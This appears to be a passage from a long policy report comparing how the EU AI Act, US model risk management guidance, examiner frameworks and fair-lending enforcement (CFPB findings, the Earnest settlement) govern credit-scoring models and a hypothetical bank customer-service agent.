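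On a literal reading, moving devices to Section B would remove both the act's duty to look for bias and its permission to use the restricted data this can require. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a maker usually needs data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law restricts. The Omnibus gave makers and users of AI a limited permission to use such data to detect and correct bias, but that permission is in Article 4a, which is not among the articles that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. A device maker would therefore need another legal basis for using the data to test for bias.

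Much would depend on what the move required the Commission to do. If the Commission had to write the AI requirements into device law by a fixed date, as it must for machinery, patients might lose little protection apart from the deployers' duties. If it only had to take the requirements into account, device law would apply in place of the AI Act until the Commission acted, and the gap on data and bias would remain until then.

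### What banks owe

Banking law is in neither list, because loans don't go through product safety certification. A bank's credit model is high-risk under Annex III, and the firm that builds it carries out the conformity assessment itself, without a notified body. The act eases some requirements for banks in a few specific clauses, which the Omnibus left unchanged. A bank that builds and uses its own model is both *provider* and deployer, and has the duties of both.

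| AI Act duty | How it applies to a bank |
|---|---|
| Quality management system | Deemed met by complying with financial rules on internal governance, except for risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting |
| Monitoring a system in use | Deemed met by complying with the same rules |
| Technical documentation and logs | Still owed, but kept with the records that financial law requires |
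| Risk management | Still owed; may be combined with existing procedures |
| Provider's monitoring after release | Still owed; may be built into existing systems if protection is equivalent |
| Training data, human oversight, accuracy and security | Owed in full |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Owed; may refer to a data protection assessment |
| Telling applicants about the AI and explaining decisions | Owed, unless other EU law already gives the explanation |

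Only the first two rows describe deemed compliance. The provisions in the next three mostly reduce paperwork. Compared with the American clauses, the relief is modest and fairly well targeted. To qualify, a bank must comply with the governance rules, whereas a Colorado insurer need only be subject to the insurance statute. The relief also mostly concerns how the bank organises its work. For example, the bank need not adopt the act's written procedure for managing data, but its training data must still meet the act's standard and it must still check them for bias.

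The second row is more doubtful. Under EU banking law, internal governance means clear lines of responsibility, internal controls, and processes to manage the risks the bank itself faces or might face. A bank can do all this well without checking whether its model has begun to refuse more applicants from one group. Deployers outside finance must monitor a high-risk system according to its maker's instructions, which might tell them to check for this. A bank that bought the same system may rely on its general governance instead. The clause treats only the monitoring duty as fulfilled, so a bank with reason to think the system is dangerous presumably must still stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities.

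A bank's national financial supervisor normally also enforces the AI Act against it, if the system is directly connected with financial services. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of many systems built on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, but not of banks' systems or AI in Annex I products. Keeping banks under their financial supervisor meets the demand for a single responsible authority. It also means that a supervisor concerned mainly with the soundness of banks will decide whether a model treats applicants fairly. As a partial check, the act lets an equality body obtain the documents it needs through the supervisor.

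### Incident reports

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report four kinds of serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. In some sectors that already report accidents to their own regulators, the act requires providers to report only the breaches of fundamental rights law.

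| Product or use | What the provider reports under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Lifts, toys and other Section A products apart from medical devices | All four kinds |
| Medical devices | Breaches of fundamental-rights law only |
| Credit models and other Annex III uses | Breaches of fundamental-rights law only, if the provider already has equivalent reporting duties; otherwise all four kinds |
| Machinery | Nothing directly; the Commission must write reporting rules into machinery law |
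| Aircraft, cars and trains | Nothing directly |

For medical devices, the legislature made the comparison itself and decided that device law captures deaths and injuries. For Annex III uses, it left the comparison open and didn't say who should make it. A bank might argue that the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, which require reports of major computer incidents, are equivalent. It could be wrong and would have no way to find out in advance, which was the flaw in Colorado's old bank clause. The answer matters less here, because a credit model is unlikely to kill anyone or damage a power station. Its most likely harm is unlawful discrimination, which the bank must report either way.

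The arrangement for medical devices is harder to judge. Suppose an AI system that reads breast scans misses more cancers in women with dense breast tissue. Under device law, the maker would handle each missed cancer as a separate possible injury. The maker must report under the AI Act only if the pattern breaches fundamental-rights law, and it will not know there is a pattern until somebody compares the cases. The act does not clearly make anyone responsible for that comparison.

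### The European Banking Authority's comparison

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes much of the detailed rulebook for banks, has come closest to a proper equivalence test. In January 2025 it set up a team to match the act's high-risk requirements with provisions of banking and payments law, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA letter on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise* (2025). The team concentrated on credit scoring. It examined laws on bank capital, consumer credit, mortgages and payment services, among others, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA factsheet on implications of EU AI Act for banking and payments* (2025).

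The EBA sent the results to the Commission in a letter dated 21 November 2025 and published the letter in December. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA letter outcome of EBA's AI Act mapping exercise* (2025) explains that the annex identifies related banking obligations even where the AI Act gives banks no relief, so the annex could support requests for more relief. The new equivalence mechanism covers only AI in products, so the Commission could not use it to grant such requests, and the legislature would have to change the act again.

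Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and EU banking and payments law, and no immediate need to write new guidelines or revise existing ones. For 2026 and 2027, the EBA planned to promote a common approach among financial supervisors and the authorities that enforce the AI Act. According to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, the EBA's letter describes how financial law already addresses key requirements of the act.

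The finding does not establish that a bank complying with financial law has done what the AI Act requires, because two laws can be free of contradictions when one of them doesn't cover the subject. Addressing a requirement is also weaker than matching it. The EBA was partly judging its own rulebook, and an agency has little reason to find its own guidelines out of date. Still, comparing requirements one at a time is the right method, and it is far more than the Texas or Colorado legislatures did in public before they accepted banking or insurance law.

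Its main limit is that it compared texts. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has looked at what banks do with AI. Linklaters reports that the ECB found only a few examples of firms that effectively applied data management standards and adapted them to AI models. The AI Act lets a bank leave some procedures, including data management, to its general governance rules. Those rules may well be adequate as written, but a supervisor has to examine the models to learn whether the bank has applied them.

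## How model risk management checks a bank's AI

American examiners judge a bank's control of its models starting from the guidance on model risk management, which describes a cycle of checks. The bank identifies its models, rates how much each one matters, tests them, has someone independent validate them, compares their forecasts with what happened, monitors them in use and makes managers answerable for the process. The regulators described these steps in detail in 2011 and more loosely in 2026, but the cycle is the same.

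Suppose a bank with $200 billion in assets builds a machine-learning model to decide on personal loans. The model predicts the probability that an applicant will default within two years by combining several hundred small decision trees, each of which raises or lowers the estimate slightly.

### Finding and rating the model

The OCC and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to data to produce quantitative estimates. The loan model qualifies, so the bank enters it in an inventory. In 2011 the regulators wanted the entry to cover the model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use, the date of its last update and how long the bank expected it to remain valid. Listing a model doesn't catch failures by itself, but the later checks cover only the models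 in the inventory.

The bank then rates the model's *materiality*, which the Federal Reserve and the other agencies base on exposure and purpose in the current text. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and models used to manage the bank's financial risks rank high. A model that decides on $6 billion of loans a year will be material on both counts and should get the most rigorous checks.

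Both measures reflect the bank's point of view. If the same bank tested a separate model on $20 million of small loans to recent immigrants, it might rate that model immaterial. It could then just list the model, monitor its performance and periodically check whether it had become material. But an applicant wrongly refused by this model is no better off than one wrongly refused by a model covering a larger portfolio. The EU AI Act and both Colorado acts base their duties on the kind of decision, regardless of portfolio size.

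### Testing before use

The developers first state what the model is for, then choose their data and test the result. In an out-of-sample test, they hold back some past loans and see how well the model predicts them. In an out-of-time test, they use loans from a later period than the training data to see whether the patterns held after a change in, say, interest rates. The 2011 guidance also called for testing with extreme input values and under conditions outside the ordinary range. These tests are good at catching coding errors and models that have memorised quirks of the training data. They also give some protection against manipulation. If a slightly higher stated income makes the score jump, the developers learn that applicants could gain by overstating their income. But a fraud ring that tries hundreds of combinations of inputs may still find one that the developers missed.

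Developers and validators must also judge whether the data are suitable. In 2011 the regulators asked whether the data were reasonably representative of the bank's portfolio or of market conditions. But a bank's portfolio consists of people it has already lent to. Data could represent that portfolio very well and still include hardly anyone from a neighbourhood the bank has long neglected, so the model would have little basis for its predictions about applicants who live there.

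### Independent validation

*Validation* is an independent check that a model is conceptually sound and performs as intended. Regulators base it on the principle of "effective challenge", which in the 2011 text depended on validators' incentives, competence and influence. Validators should have no stake in the model's approval, understand both the mathematics and the lending business, and have enough authority to get the model changed. If they found serious deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model, except under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them.

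Validators first ask whether the design makes sense. With a traditional scorecard of fifteen weighted inputs, they can read each weight and ask the developers to defend it, but nobody can do this with a model made of several hundred decision trees. The agencies acknowledged the problem in 2026, when they wrote that for some models, interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory.

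One widely used measure, the Shapley value, divides a prediction among the inputs. It averages how much the prediction moves when each input becomes known, over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. The contributions add up exactly:

predicted risk = average risk + sum of the inputs' contributions

If the average applicant has a 4% risk of default and this one has a predicted risk of 9%, the method might attribute 3 points of the difference to existing debt and 2.5 to a recent missed payment, and subtract half a point for a long account history. Validators can examine these contributions, and one with the wrong sign is a useful warning. But when two inputs move together, as income and rent do, the split between them depends on technical choices in the method, so two competent analysts can get different explanations of the same refusal.

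Validators can also build a simpler benchmark model and investigate cases where its results differ from those of the model under review. The 2011 guidance warned against taking false comfort from a close match. This warning applies especially to bias, because two models trained on the same past loans will probably both reproduce any bias in that data.

A bank normally validates a model before its first use. The 2011 text allowed exceptions, such as when data were scarce, if the bank documented the gap and added other controls. In the 2026 text, the agencies give "an urgent business need" as one example of a reason to use a model before validating it. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use.

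### Comparing forecasts with repayments

*Outcomes analysis*, the strongest part of the cycle, compares the model's predictions with what borrowers did. If a model predicts an average default risk of 3% across 10,000 loans, the bank should expect about 300 defaults. If defaults were independent, the count would fall between about 267 and 333 roughly 95% of the time, so a count of 390 would need an explanation. Because defaults rise together in a recession, the true range is wider, and the bank would have to work out whether the model or the economy caused the excess.

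The bank needs more than one such test. If every borrower's risk doubled, the model might still rank borrowers perfectly from safest to riskiest while predicting only half the defaults. The bank would miss this error if it tested only the ranking, but would catch it by comparing the total number of predicted defaults with the actual total.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is slow, because a two-year forecast takes two years to check. For this reason, the 2011 guidance recommended early-warning measures. A bank might, for example, count payments missed in the first three months. The comparison also leaves out refused applicants. A bank could learn something about them by lending to a small random sample of the people its model would reject and accepting the extra defaults. The regulators did not ask for this in either version of the guidance.

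### Monitoring and governance

Once the model is in use, the bank watches for changes in its products, customers and markets. It can compare this month's applicants with those in the training data and notice a shift well before anyone defaults. The 2011 guidance also required the bank to let only approved people alter the code, log every change, and validate material changes before putting them into use. The 2026 text mentions the frequency and scope of changes only as factors in how and when a bank validates. Under either version, twelve monthly retrainings could add up to a very different model even though none was material by itself.

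In their 2011 guidance, the regulators wanted banks to study cases in which loan officers overrule a model. They treated a high rate of overrides as a sign that the model needed work. A rate near zero can also be a bad sign, since it may mean that the officers have stopped thinking about the cases, but the regulators did not mention this. They did point out that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, an officer whose pay depends on the volume of lending will seldom complain that the model approves too many people.

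*Governance* means that named people own the model, others can restrict it, and internal auditors check that all this happens. Governance mostly catches failures of the process, such as a skipped validation or a model missing from the inventory.

| Failure mode | Step most likely to catch it in the loan model | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Biased outcomes | None reliably; fair-lending tests are a separate exercise | Creditworthy applicants whom the model refuses |
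| Unexplained decisions | Validation | Explanations that vary with the method |
| Loss of accuracy over time | Monitoring and outcomes analysis | Loans made before the results arrive |
| Change after approval | Code control and validation of changes | Many small retrainings |
| Manipulation through inputs | Development testing | Organised fraud |
| Over-reliance by human users | Analysis of overrides | Officers who never overrule the model |
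| Many firms failing together | None; each bank looks only at its own models | A flaw in data or software that many lenders share |

The model only returns a number, so it cannot fabricate content, such as a source, or exceed its permissions, such as by sending a payment.

### What the regulators changed in April 2026

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates by applying theory | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic is out, as are fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
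| Size of bank | All banks, in proportion to size and complexity | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency of validation | Review of each model at least once a year; full validation at "some fixed interval" | No set interval |
| Vendor models | Vendor supplies evidence and test results; bank plans for the vendor's failure | Bank develops an understanding of the model and monitors it; no mention of contingency plans |
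| Enforceability | Refers to "supervisory expectations" without describing its own legal status | States that it sets no enforceable standards |

The narrower definition doesn't affect the loan model, but it could affect the rules around it. The bank might, for example, automatically refuse anyone who has lived at their address for less than a year. A fixed rule like this now falls outside the guidance unless it is based on statistical or economic theory, even though it might exclude a protected group more thoroughly than the model does. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), thinks the agencies wanted to reduce the number of systems covered and to reassure banks that were unsure which tools counted. The change has some merit, because banks presumably had better uses for the time they spent validating spreadsheets.

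The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that accompanied the old text, applied that text to every banking organisation the Federal Reserve supervised, with allowance for size and complexity. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the text in 2017 but did not apply it to most banks with less than $1 billion in assets. The new $30 billion threshold is not strict. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank if its models are unusually widespread or complex, or if it does business outside traditional community banking. A $5 billion bank that lends nationwide through an app would probably meet that description, but the bank makes the initial judgement itself.

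Under the old guidance, a bank's annual review of a model could simply confirm the earlier validation. The full validation process was due only at an interval the bank chose, and the regulators described even that as "generally good practice". Sullivan & Cromwell blur this difference when they describe the guidance as requiring banks to "review or validate" every model at least once a year. The agencies therefore gave up less in 2026 than it might appear. For machine learning, a schedule tied to how often the model changes also makes more sense than a calendar, as long as the bank keeps to it. The disadvantage is that an examiner can easily show that a bank has missed a date, but will find it much harder to show that a bank has misjudged how often to validate.

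The change in enforceability goes further. The 2026 guidance states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization", but a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act on unsafe practices and breaches of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance to national banks, repeats the promise but omits the footnote. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism, which fits the footnote better.

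This changes what an examiner has to prove. If our bank had skipped validation of its loan model under the old guidance, the examiner could have cited the guidance and told the bank to validate the model. Now the examiner must show that the omission was unsafe or broke a law, which is hard until the bank has had large losses. The old guidance was not formally binding either, but banks had good reason to treat it as binding.

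### Models that the bank buys

Many banks buy their models, and vendors often keep the code, the training data or the method secret. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank was to require evidence of how the vendor had developed the model, test results and a statement of the model's limitations. It was also to find out what data the vendor had used and whether they were representative of the bank's own customers. Where the code stayed secret, the bank could rely more on benchmarks and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and watching the output. It also needed a plan in case the vendor went out of business or withdrew the product.

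In 2026 the agencies acknowledged that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. They still regard validation of vendor products as important and want the bank to understand the design and the development data, but they do not explain how a bank can understand data it has never seen. A large bank may be able to make access a condition of the contract, but a small one buying from a supplier with thousands of customers probably has to accept whatever access the supplier offers.

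A bank can check the accuracy of a credit score it buys without the vendor's help, by comparing the scores with its own customers' repayments. This comparison, a form of outcomes analysis, does not show why a particular applicant's score fell or whether the vendor's data left some groups out. Outcomes analysis can make up for much of the vendor's secrecy, but only for systems whose outputs can later be checked against what happened.

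### Generative and agentic AI

In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the 2026 guidance because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". For any tool the guidance does not cover, a bank should use its general risk management and governance practices to choose controls. Sullivan & Cromwell points out that this does not exempt the tools from supervision. The bank must still operate safely and obey the law, and an examiner can still ask how it does so.

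Novelty is an odd reason to exclude a technology, since people usually check new things more carefully. A better reason for the exclusion is that the cycle was designed for systems that produce estimates, and would fit a chatbot badly. Most chatbots would arguably have fallen outside the 2011 guidance too, because it covered only methods with quantitative output. But the regulators said in that guidance that more qualitative approaches "should also be subject to a rigorous control process". Under the 2026 footnote, banks need only have "appropriate" governance and controls, and each bank decides what is appropriate.

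The guidance is harder to apply to systems that combine models it covers with models it excludes. Our bank might use a language model to read applicants' bank statements and pass a summary, such as "irregular income", to the loan model. The guidance covers the loan model but not the language model. It does support checking the quality of the loan model's inputs, so a careful validator would check the summary. A less careful one could read the footnote as permission to skip that check.

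### A customer-service agent in the same cycle

Suppose the bank also buys an agent that answers customers' questions in a chat window. It runs on a supplier's large language model and handles two million conversations a year. It can look up accounts, block lost cards and refund fees of up to $50. The bank decides to put it through the cycle anyway.

The first step, identification, fails because the guidance defines a model as something that produces estimates, while the agent produces sentences and actions. The bank can easily fix this by widening its inventory to include such systems. Rating the agent is harder, because it has no loan portfolio and its refunds are trivial to a bank of this size. Yet if it tells thousands of customers the wrong deadline for disputing a fraudulent payment, some of them will lose money that the law would have returned to them. The bank needs to rate the agent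 by what it can do and whom that could hurt.

Development testing still applies to the agent, but it provides weaker assurance. Testers can work through the ranges of the loan model's fixed list of inputs, but customers can type anything to the agent, and the same question may get different answers on different days. If testers run 1,000 conversations and find no serious error, a standard statistical rule lets them be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3 in 1,000. Over two million conversations, that still allows up to 6,000 serious errors. The calculation also assumes that real customers behave like the test ones, which is not true of a thief trying to talk the agent into revealing someone's balance.

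Validators would have little to say about the agent's conceptual soundness, because the bank did not choose the supplier's training data or method and may know almost nothing about either. Validators could compare the agent with a rival product, but agreement between two language models is weak evidence that both are right about the bank's own fee schedule.

Outcomes analysis cannot be used on the agent, because an answer about a fee is not a forecast that later events can prove right or wrong. Somebody has to read a sample of transcripts and compare them with the bank's actual terms. This is worthwhile, but it is closer to supervising call-centre staff than to back-testing a model. The bank also loses its best protection against a secretive vendor. It could check a bought credit score against repayments without seeing the code, but for the agent it has neither the code nor outcomes to check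 against.

Monitoring still makes sense for the agent, but it has to be faster. A quarterly report can prompt a correction to the loan model before the next quarter's lending, but by the time such a report covers the agent's actions, refunds have gone out and customers have found their cards blocked. The supplier may also update the language model without the bank's approval, leaving the bank with a version it has not tested.

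The governance requirements of model risk management apply to the agent almost unchanged. It needs an owner, documentation and an auditor as much as the loan model does. It also needs permissions that software enforces, so that it cannot refund $500 however persuasive the customer is. Model risk management has only a rough equivalent, the limits that a bank places on how its staff use a model, because it was designed for models that did not take actions.

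### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC addressed several of these problems on 4 November 2026, when it published its *Super Intelligence* (2026) bulletin and an accompanying framework for examiners. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance still covers other models. The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the agency calls pillars. The questions in the last column show how an examiner might apply the components to the customer-service agent.

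| Pillar | Components | Possible questions about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which accounts can it see, and what may it do to them? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | Can the bank undo a mistaken refund or a blocked card? |
| Control | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Who approves the larger refunds? Could a customer's message make it disclose someone else's data? |
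| Oversight | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who answers for it, and do managers hear about rare but serious errors? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience | Can staff switch it off and still serve customers? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Does the bank test it again after the supplier's updates? |

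(The OCC also lists human controls under oversight, and cybersecurity under resilience.)

The framework distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who approves each output or action before it takes effect, from a human *on* the loop, who watches the system and has a practical ability to step in. For the agent, the bank might have a person approve each account closure and watch everything else, since nobody could approve two million conversations.

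The OCC's illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers departs furthest from the April guidance. A bank may classify a system by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The simple agent would probably not count as a model under the April definition. Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are and how the decision affects customers. The last factor covers harm to customers who are refused or misinformed, which a rating by portfolio size can miss.

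According to Morrison Foerster, a bank using the framework may also adjust the scope, frequency and independence of validation based on how fast a system changes, how much its answers vary and whether a third party keeps updating it. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Both approaches suit the agent much better than back-testing does. They help the bank choose what to examine, but it still has to decide what result would be good enough.

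The framework is even less binding than the April guidance. The guidance describes sound practice for banks, whereas the OCC wrote the framework for its own staff. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the agency does not expect banks to use it to assess their own systems. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and a bank need not define a separate risk appetite for it. If a law deemed banks compliant because they were subject to this framework, their compliance would rest on a list of matters that an examiner may or may not raise.

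The guidance may have more practical influence than legal force. Schroeder (2026) notes in the Reuters report *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically follow such documents closely. They have reason to, since they now know what the examiner is likely to ask. But a bank that has prepared an answer to every question may still have a poor AI agent, and the framework alone would give the examiner no standard to hold the agent to.

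### The state playbook and the promised consultation

State regulators acted weeks before the OCC. On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released an *AI Supervisory Framework* to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms, according to Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the framework contains questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) adds that the framework covers the generative systems that the federal guidance leaves out.

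According to Pape, state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks by number, not by assets. Many of these banks are far below the $30 billion mark, so the playbook reaches lenders that the federal agencies have mostly told not to worry about the April guidance. It also reaches non-bank lenders, which make many of the same decisions about consumers as banks. Like the OCC's framework, it is a resource for examiners, so its effect will depend on how many of them use it and how well they understand the systems they review.

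In April the OCC wrote that the three federal agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July the consultancy CRA still described the request as planned, in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). A request for information only collects opinions, so the agencies would still need to take a further step to bring generative and agentic AI within the guidance.

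State attorneys general wrote to Congress in September to warn that AI threatens the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts them with the federal banking agencies, which had "spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance".

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

CRA describe international approaches to model and AI risk as "increasingly divergent", and the main difference is whether the rules cover AI. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority set out its principles in 2023 in supervisory statement SS1/23, which applies to banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. Its definition of a model covers qualitative as well as quantitative output, so a system that produces text can still count as a model. The statement does not exclude AI, and it treats poor explainability and possible bias in the data as factors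 for a bank to consider when rating a model's complexity.

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods in the definition of a model in its Guideline E-23. It published the final guideline in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines on AI risk for all kinds of financial institution, which expressly include generative AI and AI agents. A firm would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it.

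A bank with offices in New York and Toronto could therefore run one customer-service agent under two regimes. In Toronto the agent would count as a model from May 2027, so the bank would have to list it in its model inventory, rate its risk and validate it. In New York the bank would choose its own controls, and an examiner might ask about them.

Even where model risk rules cover AI, banks may be unable to follow them for their most complex models. The Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that helps financial supervisors around the world, published *Managing explanations* in September 2025. The paper, by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and Yong, argues that existing guidelines on model risk rarely require explainability by name but imply it almost throughout. A bank cannot document how a model works, defend its design to a validator or describe its limits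 to the board unless somebody understands it, and nobody fully understands the most complex AI models. The available explanation techniques can be inaccurate or unstable, as the Shapley values were for the loan model. A bank that followed the guidelines strictly might therefore have to give up its best-performing models.

The paper mainly proposes that regulators openly accept a trade-off. A bank could use a complex model that it can only partly explain, if the model performed better than simpler ones and the bank added safeguards such as closer monitoring, better data governance and human oversight. Where the model helps set the bank's capital, regulators could limit it to certain kinds of exposure or set a minimum for the result.

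Accepting less explainability in exchange for better performance is sensible for limiting a bank's own losses, since good forecasts with tight limits protect depositors whether or not anyone can explain them. It works less well for loan applicants. The bank would measure performance only on the loans it made, which exclude refused applicants, and greater accuracy doesn't give those applicants a reason for the refusal. The trade-off also assumes that the bank can measure performance. It can do this for the loan model once repayments come in, but for the customer-service agent it would first have to decide what counts as a correct answer and then pay people to check.

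## What examiners and investigators have found in finance

Examiners see how banks check their AI in practice, but they rarely publish what they find. In the United States, the public evidence consists of a few summaries, settlements and audits, mostly about lending. Most of it comes from consumer protection and fair-lending law, and very little from bank model risk management, partly because findings in that area are usually secret.

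### Card and car lenders

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published the most detailed findings in *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025), which covers credit card issuers and car lenders that used scoring models, some of them built with machine learning. Examiners checked whether these lenders complied with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending and gives rejected applicants the right to know why.

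At the card issuers, Black and Hispanic applicants fared worse than white applicants in approvals and pricing. The examiners' analysis suggested that how the lenders built or used their models caused some of the gap. The examiners then built alternative models with the same type of algorithm and credit strategy, using open-source software designed to reduce disparities. For most of the models they reviewed, they found a potential replacement that appeared to narrow the gap meaningfully while predicting about as well.

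Lawyers call this a search for *less discriminatory alternatives*. It comes from the doctrine of *disparate impact*, under which a practice can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate. A lender whose model produces a disparity must show that the model serves a legitimate business need. Even then, the lender may be liable if another model would meet that need with less discriminatory effect.

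Suppose a card issuer's model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. Analysts retrain it 200 times, changing the inputs or adding a penalty for the gap between the groups, and test each version on past accounts. One version approves 59% and 50% and ranks borrowers by risk almost as accurately. The issuer then has to decide whether the small loss of accuracy matters to its business, and record why. (Card issuers generally may not ask applicants their race, so analysts usually estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds some error.)

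A validator who checks only how well a model predicts would pass both versions and have no reason to prefer the fairer one. But validators already build benchmark models to compare with the one under review, so they could also count approvals by group with little new technique. The CFPB's examiners did this because fair-lending law gave them a reason to.

Some of the car lenders' models used more than a thousand input variables, many of them unusual in credit scoring, and the lenders had no adequate process for checking whether a variable was acting as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. They kept variables that might predict such characteristics if their analysis showed any purported gain in accuracy, without having to measure how large the gain was. This is a weakness in model development as well as in fair lending, because a good validator should ask what each group of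 inputs contributes even when not testing for discrimination.

### Reasons that may not be the real ones

The car lenders also had trouble with *adverse-action reasons*, the specific reasons that a lender must give an applicant it turns down. Under the CFPB's interpretation of its lending rule, Regulation B, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When a model uses a thousand variables, the lender usually needs a second method, such as the Shapley value, to estimate how much each one lowered the score. The lender then turns the largest contributions into phrases such as "too many recent credit applications". Different versions of the Shapley value can produce different reasons.

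CFPB examiners found that the lenders had not checked whether their processes produced accurate reasons for refusing credit. One way to check is to take a refused application, improve the factor named in the refusal letter and run the model again. If the score hardly changes, the applicant has probably received poor advice. The examiners told the lenders to test their methods, and the lenders reported back on their efforts.

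Model risk management could have caught this problem, because a method that assigns numbers to a model's inputs is easy to treat as a model itself or as part of the one it explains. But the public cannot tell whether anyone had applied model risk management to these systems. The CFPB does not name the lenders, and it writes about "institutions" in the plural even when a finding may concern only one. Some may have been non-bank lenders that never had a bank examiner.

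The findings also have limits. The examiners described the better models as "potential" alternatives and published no figures for the disparities or accuracy. They criticised the lenders' controls but did not announce that any lender had broken the ban on discrimination. Still, the findings are stronger evidence than a complaint or a survey, because the examiners had access to the models and data and ran the search themselves.

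### What happened to the federal expectations

The federal government soon began to abandon disparate impact, the doctrine behind the search for alternatives. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in November the CFPB proposed removing the doctrine from Regulation B. *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a note from the law firm Paul Hastings, advised lenders to keep testing anyway, because state agencies and private plaintiffs could still bring such cases. It added that some states were hiring former CFPB staff.

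The duty to give reasons is more secure than disparate impact in lending because Congress wrote it into the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Disparate impact has depended mainly on regulations and court decisions, so an administration can drop it more easily. Any clause that accepts federal supervision in place of a state AI law is exposed to such changes. A legislature reading the CFPB's findings in January 2025 might reasonably have expected federal examiners to make lenders look for fairer models. Within months that was no longer a safe assumption, although no one had amended the federal statute.

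### Earnest: a rule, a scorecard and a drop-down menu

On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation, so they remain one side's account. The settlement, titled *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes in detail how each alleged failure happened.

The first concerned the Cohort Default Rate, a variable in Earnest's model for refinancing student loans. It is the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default, and it affected each applicant's score until September 2017. A graduate with a good income could therefore lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted. The attorney general alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms.

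The second was a fixed rule. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card, before assessing whether the person could repay. The attorney general alleged that this risked discrimination by national origin. The rule would probably fall outside the 2026 guidance on model risk management, which no longer covers most fixed rules.

Staff chose the reasons given in letters to refused applicants from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu omitted educational factors that the models used. An employee who could not find the real reason allegedly picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. That model sometimes produced nothing specific, and an employee then had to work out the reason without being able to see how the scoring model had reached its result.

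According to the attorney general, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Its policy was that its compliance officer should receive written certification that each new lending criterion met fair-lending rules, but the officer never received any. Earnest later built a model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its earlier lending decisions, so any unfairness in those decisions could have carried over.

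*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) presents the case as one about AI, which is only partly true. The refinancing model was at first a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen by hand, and the immigration rule needed no model. The case is better evidence that lenders can discriminate with simple tools than that machine learning creates a new danger.

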